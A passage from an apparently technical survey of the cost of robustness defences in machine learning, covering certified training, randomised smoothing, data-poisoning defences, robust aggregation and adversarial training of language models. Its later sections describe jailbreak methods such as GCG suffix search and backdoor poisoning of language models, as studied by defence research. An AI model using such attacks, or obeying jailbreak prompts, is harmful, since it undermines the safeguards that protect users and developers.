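| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
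| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, these networks misclassify more than 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The best adversarially trained network misclassifies about 6% and withstands AutoAttack on twice as many images as can be certified for the standard network here. Few operators would accept that loss of accuracy in return for a proof of robustness.

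The undecided images also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If most of those images are safe, the wide network is more robust. The verifier reached its time limit in 2,994 of 60,000 checks, and those checks alone would have taken about 35 days if run one after another. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used machines with four H100 GPUs each to calculate certified accuracy on every dataset except handwritten digits.

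Recent methods improve accuracy by having the network learn from an adversarially trained "teacher". *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports gains in line with the best earlier advances, but its method needs noticeably more computation in training or verification. The method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has higher certified accuracy than that one, but generally lower clean accuracy.

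For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an older design called SortNet still certifies more images than the new ReLU networks. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network, so its scores can never change by more than the image does, and the winning class's lead over the runner-up determines how large a change the network is guaranteed to withstand. According to Cullen and colleagues, Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than randomised smoothing, but they work with fewer network designs and often certify smaller changes.

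### What verifiers can handle

The competition regularly measures how far verification scales. Seven programs were ranked in the final results in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In both 2025 and 2026, the rules set a six-hour limit for each set of problems, and the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a GPU. The table shows some of the 2026 results, counting a problem as solved if the program found either a proof or a counterexample.

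| Task | Weights in the network | Time limit per problem | Solved by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 100 seconds | 150 of 150 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
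| Networks trained with bounds | not stated | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |

Progress on the collision-avoidance networks is clear, because some of the original checks took days and some never finished. The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because there were only 18 problems and in some the attacker could change just one pixel. Network design also matters. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights, α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 problems at a budget of 1/255. Another program reported solving all 200. But the α,β-CROWN team chose these problems and left out most images with known counterexamples, so the test might not catch a program that wrongly labels images safe.

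Wrong proofs are a concern because verifiers are complicated programs. In 2026, the organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed program and one from the winner as incorrect, though this count includes missing counterexamples. Verifiers also tend to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas the network computes with rounded numbers, so a proof can be wrong for an image whose score is extremely close to the boundary.

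The 2026 results also suggest that verifiers have become easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second, took two months to build with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition and gave no incorrect answers. The winner solved 3,164. One of Vibecheck's makers, Stanley Bak, has long researched verification and is an organiser of the competition, so a team without his experience might not do as well.

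A deliberately simple program called SuperSimple is better evidence of what a newcomer could achieve. It runs an attack and then tries linear bounds from an existing library, with no branch-and-bound. It solved 149 of the 150 malware problems. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it found counterexamples but proved no images safe, partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which also chose these two sets of problems, had removed images that basic linear bounds could certify.

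### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to every colour value of an image, runs the network on the result, and repeats this many times. The prediction is the class that the network outputs most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

Suppose that at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would vote for the winning class, with $p$ greater than one half. The prediction then cannot change within a radius of

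$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all colour values.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the winning class's region has a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. A move of length $r$ then lowers the winning class's share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from $p$ alone.

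Smoothing has much lighter requirements than verification. The network can have any design, and its training needs little change beyond adding noise to the images, which takes almost no extra computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing has so far scaled to larger models and datasets than exact certificates, with better certified accuracy. But smoothing moves the computation from training the network to running it, because the operator has to estimate $p$ from samples.

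### The price of a larger radius

If all $n$ noisy copies vote for the same class, the operator can be confident that $p$ is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a false certificate. If $p$ were smaller, a unanimous vote would have probability below $\alpha$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this bound gives the following radii.

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
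|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Taking a thousand times as many samples increases the radius by a factor of only about 2.5. A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million samples. This is because the tail of a normal distribution falls off so steeply that each increase in the radius requires far stronger evidence.

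Extra samples help even less when the vote is not unanimous. If 1% of the copies vote for another class, 1,000 samples certify a radius of about 0.99 and 100,000 samples about 1.15, and no number of samples can raise it above 1.16. The designer can instead increase $\sigma$, which enlarges the radius for the same vote, but stronger noise hides more of the picture and makes the network less accurate.

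A prediction needs far fewer samples than a certificate, because the operator only has to know which class is ahead. At the same failure probability of 0.001, eleven unanimous votes are enough. If the votes split 60 to 40 between two classes, a prediction takes roughly 270. If a network needs a millisecond per copy, a prediction from eleven votes takes about a hundredth of a second, while a certificate with 100,000 samples takes 100 seconds. Certifying 10,000 test images at that rate would take more than eleven days on one GPU.

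A company that only wants to know its classifier's certified accuracy can run the full test once, before release, and use the smaller vote for predictions afterwards. If it needs a certificate for every incoming image, it must run the full test each time, which takes far more computation. *RRISE* (2026) says that this makes smoothing certificates hard to use where answers must be fast. Cullen and colleagues point out that the samples are independent, so an operator can spread them over any number of GPUs. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

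### Current accuracy and cheaper certificates

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certifying 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% of ImageNet images at 1.5. Its clean accuracies, 85.4% and 72.3%, are much closer to those of ordinary networks than to those of networks trained with bounds. It also reports certifying 12.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0 with $\sigma=0.5$, but under the standard formula even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 1.91. The method must therefore use more samples or something other than the standard formula.

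Another approach uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) acknowledges that such methods have the best certified accuracy on ImageNet, but reports that its method is 9 to 12 times faster. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) estimates a suitable noise level for each image instead of using one level for all.

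Certificates typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). Researchers have tried to cut this number by using fewer samples for easy images, reusing results from related classifiers, or stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient for a chosen radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cites a finding that relatively few samples can give useful certificates. The table of radii supports this, since 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.75. An operator who needs no larger radius would waste computation by taking 100,000 samples.

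*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* goes further and replaces most of the sampling with a cheaper proxy. The resulting guarantee is marginal, which means it limits the share of false certificates across many images but does not cover each image individually. This may be enough for a company that wants to estimate its system's overall performance, but it is less suitable against an attacker, who can search for images whose certificates are false.

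### What learning theory requires

More computation cannot make up for missing data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a simple model in which each class forms a round cloud of points. In some cases, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. At that rate, going from CIFAR-10 images to ImageNet photographs, which have 49 times as many values, would require up to about seven times as many examples.

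In this model, no training algorithm can avoid the extra examples, but that result depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model, where each input value is either −1 or +1, rounding every value before classifying it erases small changes and removes the need for extra examples. Real photographs fit neither model exactly, but the record adversarially trained network needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

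Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that no algorithm can robustly learn nontrivial rules for every possible data distribution, even if the attacker can change only one bit of the input. Under suitable assumptions about the distribution, such as that nearby inputs have similar probabilities, algorithms can robustly learn some simple rules if the attacker can change only a few bits.

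One definition of robustness requires the classifier to give the changed input its own true label. Most work on images instead requires it to keep the original label, on the assumption that a small change never alters what the picture shows. Under this second definition, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that robust learning is possible for a very broad range of classifiers without assumptions about the distribution of the data, though it may need far more examples. A designer therefore has to assume something about the data, the attacker or the meaning of small changes. A company cannot use such theorems to work out how many photographs it needs, so they explain why robustness is difficult but are little help in planning a project.

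### Attackers who ignore the budget

All these certificates depend on how the designer measures the size of a change. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate for one distance can offer little protection under another. With $d$ colour values, a Euclidean radius of $R$ guarantees safety only against changes of up to $R/\sqrt{d}$ in every value at once. To cover the usual limit of 8/255 per value, a certificate needs a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, which 100,000 unanimous votes can provide at $\sigma=0.5$. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the radius must be 12.2.

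Some changes that people hardly notice are very large by either measure. Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white. Shifting it one pixel sideways changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, from one extreme to the other. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, five times the largest radius in the table. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attackers who shift, rotate or crop a picture, or who put a sticker on a road sign.

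The operator also cannot tell from a certificate whether somebody has tampered with an image. If the attacker stayed within the certified radius, the original image would have received the same label. A larger change can give the image a wrong label with a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend that only trusted users see the certificates. They also warn of "more security theater than actual security" if users who hear the word "guarantee" neglect other protection.

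Cullen and colleagues also note that defenders of certificates could reply that even a limited guarantee improves security, and that the present methods are for technical users who can understand the limits. They accept that partial protection has value but think that people will misunderstand it. This objection is mostly to how people describe and use certificates, and it does not make the proofs less valid. Small changes also matter because a classifier that fails when each colour value moves slightly will also fail against an attacker who can do this and more. A certificate can rule out that weakness, though it cannot show that the classifier has no others.

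Researchers can also certify classifiers against more realistic changes. Cullen and colleagues mention work on edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions in a sequence and suits files better than a distance between pixels. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a camera moves or turns while viewing indoor objects, and the best programs solved 99 of 100. But the movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, were far too small to matter to a robot.

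### Use in safety-critical systems

Verification suits some control systems much better than image recognition. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. A verifier can prove a statement about a whole range of flight situations, which is more meaningful to an engineer than a proof about small changes to pixels. The aim is also different, since the proof has to rule out dangerous behaviour even when nobody is attacking.

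Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment company, contributed a set of problems on networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The properties to prove include that the estimate stays within an expected range and that it moves in the right direction as the inputs change. Seven programs in the 2026 competition solved all 62 problems. According to the company, aviation authorities require strong evidence before they approve safety-critical functions, and checking trained networks is an important part of producing that evidence. Unlike ordinary image-recognition companies, manufacturers therefore have a regulatory reason to pay for verification.

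Collins Aerospace describes the networks as a realistic use case for future avionics, but none of the work discussed here mentions an aircraft or other product in service that relies on such a proof. Cullen and colleagues say that research projects on certification are still at a low level of technology readiness, and call for well-tested, openly available software. Computing time is no longer the main obstacle for the small networks in these aerospace problems. For photographs, an operator would still have to accept a large loss of accuracy or run thousands of extra predictions per image, and many attackers could get around the resulting guarantee.

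## Defences against poisoned training data

A certificate for an image is of little use if the attacker has already tampered with the classifier's training data. Reject-on-negative-impact, a well-known defence against such poisoning, retrains the classifier with and without each new training example. This multiplies the computation needed for training but doesn't affect prediction. Partition aggregation, another well-known defence, trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It adds little computation during training, but each prediction takes many times more because every model has to run.

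### Testing each message before learning from it

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes learns by counting words. It gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w},$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages that do.

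Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "tender" appears in one spam message and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.02. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages, each containing an entire dictionary. After the filter trains on them, "tender" appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.67. A more common word, found in ten spam messages and 500 legitimate ones before the attack, rises only from 0.02 to 0.18. The attack therefore does most damage through rare words, which are plentiful in legitimate mail. In the experiments, an attack of this size, using 90,000 words from online discussion groups, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

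Reject-on-negative-impact measures what each new message does to the filter. Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail, trained the filter on the 20 with and without the new message, and compared its mistakes on the 50. They did this with five separate draws and averaged the results. Each new message therefore takes ten fits, and 1,000 new messages take

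$$1{,}000\times 5\times 2 = 10{,}000\ \text{fits}.$$

A designer who uses the same five draws for every message needs only five fits without a new message, which reduces the total to 5,005. Either total is practical for SpamBayes because each fit only counts the words in 20 or 21 messages.

The original test covered 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 dictionary attacks. The defence caught every attack and flagged no ordinary spam. Adding an attack message to the training set reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold between the two figures separated them. Even a harmless message could have a large effect because the filter was trained on only 20 messages, which made attacks easier to detect but the measurement noisy. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary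 and planned larger ones.

The defence failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one particular future message. A dishonest contractor might send spam containing a competitor's name and products so that the filter later discards the competitor's bid. The validation messages don't include that bid, so training on the spam doesn't increase the filter's errors on them. Training the filter more times would not help, because the designer would need to know which message the attacker wants to block.

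Soon after the paper appeared, Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that the idea might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied in the thread *interesting paper* that he thought he already did something similar by intuition when he trained the filter by hand. Neither mentioned computing time, and the exchange does not show whether anyone built an automatic version.

### Fifty models and a vote

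Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do not try to find the poisoned examples at all. Their method limits how much damage each one can do:

1. It computes a number from the content of each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and divides by $k$. The remainder determines which of $k$ parts the example joins.
2. It trains one model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, it runs all $k$ models and takes the most common answer.

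Adding or removing one example can change only one vote. An example's content alone determines its part, so adding or removing it leaves the other $k-1$ parts unchanged. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that identical data always produce an identical model. The models trained on the unchanged parts therefore vote as before.

Take 50,000 training images and 50 models, and suppose that 35 models vote "cat", 10 vote "dog" and 5 vote for other classes. The worst a single poisoned image can do is turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead by two. After twelve such changes the vote is 23 to 22 and "cat" still wins. A thirteenth makes it 22 to 23. In general, the number of changes that a prediction tolerates is

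$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading class and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here the lead is 25, so $r$ is 12 either way.

Twelve images are 0.024% of the data. If the attacker alters existing images, the guarantee covers only six, because each alteration removes one image and inserts another, possibly in a different part. These are small numbers, but so are some attacks. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, cite a finding that an attacker can plant a backdoor by corrupting as little as 0.01% of the data, which would be five images here. (A backdoor makes a model misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen.)

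The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned images look like and whatever the attacker knows. It does not require clean data to start from, nor does it require a convex loss or a unique equilibrium, as the game-trained spam filters do.

### Computation and accuracy

Each of the 50 models learns from a fiftieth of the data, so training all of them takes about as many steps as training one model on all of it. Levine and Feizi needed 1.49 minutes per model on CIFAR-10, or about 75 minutes for all 50 on one GPU. A designer with 50 GPUs could finish in a minute and a half. The total time grows with the number of models, to about five hours for 1,000, because each training run takes some time to start, however little data it uses. Applying reject-on-negative-impact to 1,000 new images, at 1.49 minutes per fit, would take more than ten days on one GPU.

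With partition aggregation, prediction takes 50 times as much computation if each of the 50 models is as large as the single model they replace. The method also needs storage for all 50 networks, whereas randomised smoothing runs a single network many times.

The loss of accuracy is harder to accept. Levine and Feizi report these results for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs:

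| Images | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
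| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The method works well on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, each of the 50 models sees only about 1,000 images, and their vote is right 70% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary network of a more recent design. The largest possible guarantee is half the number of models, so adding models raises it, but this also leaves each model less data to train on. With 250 models, the votes on CIFAR-10 are so scattered that the typical guarantee shrinks.

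The defence regains most of the lost accuracy if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every model can then first learn general visual features from all 50,000 images without their labels. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89.02% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and tolerated 392 changed labels on half of the test images. It would suit a company that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them, but not one that collects both from the web.

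### Cheaper votes on a larger collection

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that a model in the vote can be smaller if it has less to learn from. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, the number of units in each layer. Dividing the width by $\sqrt{k}$ therefore cuts the computation per model to about $1/k$, so $k$ narrow models together need about as much as one wide model. Wang and Feizi tested this approach on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

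| Models | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds | 52.53% |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 28.9 seconds | 35.92% |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 47.2 seconds | 25.96% |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds | 18.29% |

Training was faster than for a single model. Prediction with 16 models took eight times as long as with one, rather than 16 times, and 5.7 times as long when the computer processed more images at once. Using narrower models did not fully offset the extra prediction time because the final layer, which scores 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width. An operator could probably accept two minutes for 50,000 images, but would be unlikely to accept an accuracy of 18%. Even with three models, accuracy fell by more than 16 percentage points, and three models can guarantee a prediction against the insertion or removal of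 at most one image.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many models a task can support, before training them all, by training one model on a small fraction of the data and checking whether it is still accurate. If a thousandth of the data is enough, the designer can train about a thousand models. Partition aggregation therefore suits tasks with far more data than one accurate model needs.

The vote also gave some protection beyond its guarantee, which covers at most eight changes. With 32 poisoned photographs carrying a large black patch, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single model and 23% against 16 models. With 384 poisoned photographs, it succeeded about 97% of the time even against the 16 models. According to Wang and Feizi, splitting the data helps because an attack needs a certain absolute number of poisoned examples to succeed, and each model receives fewer of them.

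### Getting more from the same votes

Later defences give stronger guarantees, but the extra computation they need varies widely. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) use each example to train several models instead of one. A poisoned image then reaches more models, but some of these may already have voted for the wrong class, so it does less harm than the number of models it reaches would suggest. On CIFAR-10, the share of test images classified correctly with a guarantee against ten changes to the training data rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. This took 1,600 models instead of 50, which meant 32 times the computation in both training and prediction.

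A second round of voting achieves a similar gain without the extra models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) has every model choose between the two leading classes. In the example above, the five models that voted for neither "cat" nor "dog" now choose one of them. If four prefer "cat", the result is 39 to 11 and the lead grows from 25 to 28. The guarantee does not depend on this lead alone, because an attacker can also try to change which classes reach the second round. Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to three or four percentage points, and in some cases their method did better than the 2022 method while using about a thirty-second of the training computation.

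All these methods assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a model completely. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. To overturn the vote of 35 to 10, an attacker has to change the votes of thirteen models. If each of them withstands four changed labels but not five, the attacker needs 65 changes, and the prediction tolerates 64 instead of 12. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels tolerated was up to 26.5% higher with ten models analysed in this way than with 1,000 models. Using so few models would remove most of the computation needed for prediction. But the method covers only changed labels, and the main results are for infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation that makes the exact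 calculation possible.

Better voting may not improve these defences much further. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as any method could. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

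### Dishonest participants in shared training

Several organisations can train a model together without pooling their data. Each participant computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. One dishonest participant can move the average anywhere. If eight participants send values near 1 and the ninth sends 1,000, the average is about 112, but the median is still about 1. Robust statistics is the study of estimates, like the median, that a corrupted minority cannot move far, and robust aggregation applies these estimates to gradients.

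The guarantee holds only if the share of dishonest participants stays below an assumed limit, usually half. An attacker who can register any number of fake participants can exceed that limit. The server also cannot easily tell attackers from honest participants with unusual data, and ignoring those honest participants makes the model worse.

Taking the median of the participants' gradients instead of the average requires trivial computation. *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) reports that the median of nine gradients with 1.25 million values each took 0.0002 seconds to compute, against 0.00005 seconds for the average. However, gradients can reveal the data behind them, and the computation is no longer trivial when participants also want to keep their gradients secret from the server.

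Homomorphic encryption can keep data secret by letting the server calculate with encrypted numbers. Averaging needs only addition and takes 1.1 seconds per update. A median needs comparisons, which are very slow on encrypted numbers, and one robust update took more than two minutes even with a smaller model. Allouah and colleagues describe this as a 110-fold slowdown. At these speeds, 300 updates would take about six minutes with averaging and ten hours with the robust method.

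The participants can instead add random noise to their gradients, which takes almost no computation but costs accuracy. For a class of well-behaved (strongly convex) training problems with $n$ participants, $m$ examples each, $d$ model parameters and a privacy level $\epsilon$ (smaller is more private), privacy alone adds a training error of order $d/(\epsilon^2 n m^2)$. If $f$ of the participants are dishonest, robustness adds a further error of order

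$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\epsilon^2m^2}.$$

Increasing the number of participants from 100 to 10,000 divides the privacy error by 100, but if a tenth of them are dishonest in both cases, the error they add does not shrink. One aggregation method achieves the smallest possible error, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dishonest participants.

Allouah and colleagues recommend weaker threat models as a solution. They cite a system with two servers that do not collude and that use some data of their own to detect attackers. With 100 participants, it trained a model of 270,000 parameters in about 100 seconds, and it lost at most 3% in accuracy when a fifth of the participants were dishonest. Participants have to trust the operators of the two servers not to share what they see.

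### Language models

Voting is harder to apply to language models, because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token affects all the later ones. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that defences developed for classification do not carry over to text generation. Ghitu and Wicker have since adapted partition aggregation to text generation by having the models vote on every token.

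They also distinguish stability, which means that poisoning cannot change the text at all, from validity, which means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. If the leading token has 35 votes, the runner-up 10 and a third token 5, thirteen poisoned examples can change the output to the runner-up. To produce a harmful token that received no votes, the attacker has to take 18 votes from the leader, leaving it with 17. For a payment assistant, guaranteeing that the account number cannot become the attacker's matters more than guaranteeing the wording of the reply.

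Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of a model's calls to outside software tools when an attacker changes up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting among models cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Training took little extra computation, but they call the delay in producing text an open challenge. With 50 models, a 200-token reply takes 10,000 model runs instead of 200. Fine-tuning only part of each model shortened the delay substantially but weakened the guarantees.

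These guarantees cover the data for post-training, when developers adapt a general model to instructions or preferences. They do not cover pretraining, when the model first learns from a huge collection of text. All the models in the vote start from the same pretrained model, so one poisoned pretraining document could influence every vote. Extending the guarantees to pretraining would require pretraining each model separately on a fraction of the text, and the ImageNet results suggest how much accuracy the models might lose.

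Other defences use only one model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that filter suspicious examples before training, reduce their influence during training, or use a small clean dataset to detect and repair a poisoned model afterwards. The 2025 review reports that further training on trusted data makes some attacks less successful but does not stop every attack, and that adding clean examples of the task to the prompt can also help. Developers already know how to budget for further training, since they often fine-tune models anyway. None of these methods provides the guarantee that a vote does, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that filters and similar heuristics have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

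A developer can also record the source of each example and accept only sources it trusts. This takes staff time but no extra computation in training or prediction. None of the studies discussed here documents how many companies do this, or whether any considered partition aggregation first. Checking sources is realistic for a few thousand fine-tuning examples from known contributors. For collections of millions or billions of examples, Wang and Feizi write that it is becoming impossible to ensure that every one is reliable.

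## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but even when the training data is clean, users can often get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt worded or altered so that the model complies. Adversarial training uses the same min-max objective for language models as for images. Developers use an attack to find prompts that currently jailbreak the model, then train the model to refuse them in the next update. For images, $K$ attack steps make training take up to about $K+1$ times as long, but for text, preparing a single attacked example can take thousands of runs of the model.

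### Why text attacks take so much computation

An attack on an image changes every colour value slightly, in the direction the gradient gives. An attacker can't change a prompt this way, because it is a sequence of tokens and each token can only be replaced with another. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient estimates how the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. But replacing a token changes them a lot, which makes the estimate unreliable, so the attacker has to try replacements and run the model on each one.

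The standard attack of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short string of tokens to a request. In each round it uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token strings, so the search covers only a tiny fraction of them.

In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues built this attack into a training method called R2D2. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each attacked prompt. R2D2 reduces this work by refreshing its attacks only every few training steps. Even so, *MixAT* (2025), which proposes a method that needs less computation, reports a total of over 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

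Later papers still give this as the reason to avoid text attacks during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the approach "often impractical", and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also cites the large amount of compute it needs. But a machine with eight GPUs can finish 100 GPU-hours of work in about half a day. If compute grew in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times larger would take 10,000 GPU-hours. That would be a serious obstacle for a university group, but hardly for a company that can pretrain a model of that size.

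### Attacking the embeddings instead

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by changing the embeddings directly, without looking for tokens that would produce the change. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)\big),$$

where $E(x)$ holds the embeddings of a harmful request, $\delta$ is the change to them, and $\hat y$ is a harmful answer that the attack tries to make more likely. As with images, $\delta$ must stay within a budget. After ten steps, the update makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, because without them a model can learn to refuse everything.

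Each attacked prompt takes 20 passes instead of 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving for the whole training run, but that figure is for CAPO, a variant that needs fewer updates. The settings they list for CAT imply a saving of about 138-fold. At the 3.2 seconds they measured per update, CAT's 780 updates take about 42 minutes on one GPU.

The altered embeddings usually match no real tokens, so no user could type them, but training against them still helped against real prompts. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. Fine-tuning another model the same way but without attacks did not make it more robust. The evidence is thin, because the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and the rewriting attack still often succeeded against two of the other models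 trained with CAT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, based on a much simplified model, of why the protection carries over to real prompts.

*MixAT* tested more attacks and found larger gaps. It counts a defense as failing on a request if any of the attacks succeeds, which is closer to how a determined user would behave. Its own method first paraphrases the harmful request, which takes little computation, and then alters the embeddings of the paraphrase. The table gives its results for Zephyr-7B. The look-alike requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

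| Training | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests answered | Look-alike requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 30.0% | 33.6% | 56.1% |
| CAT | 70.0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 97.5% | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% |

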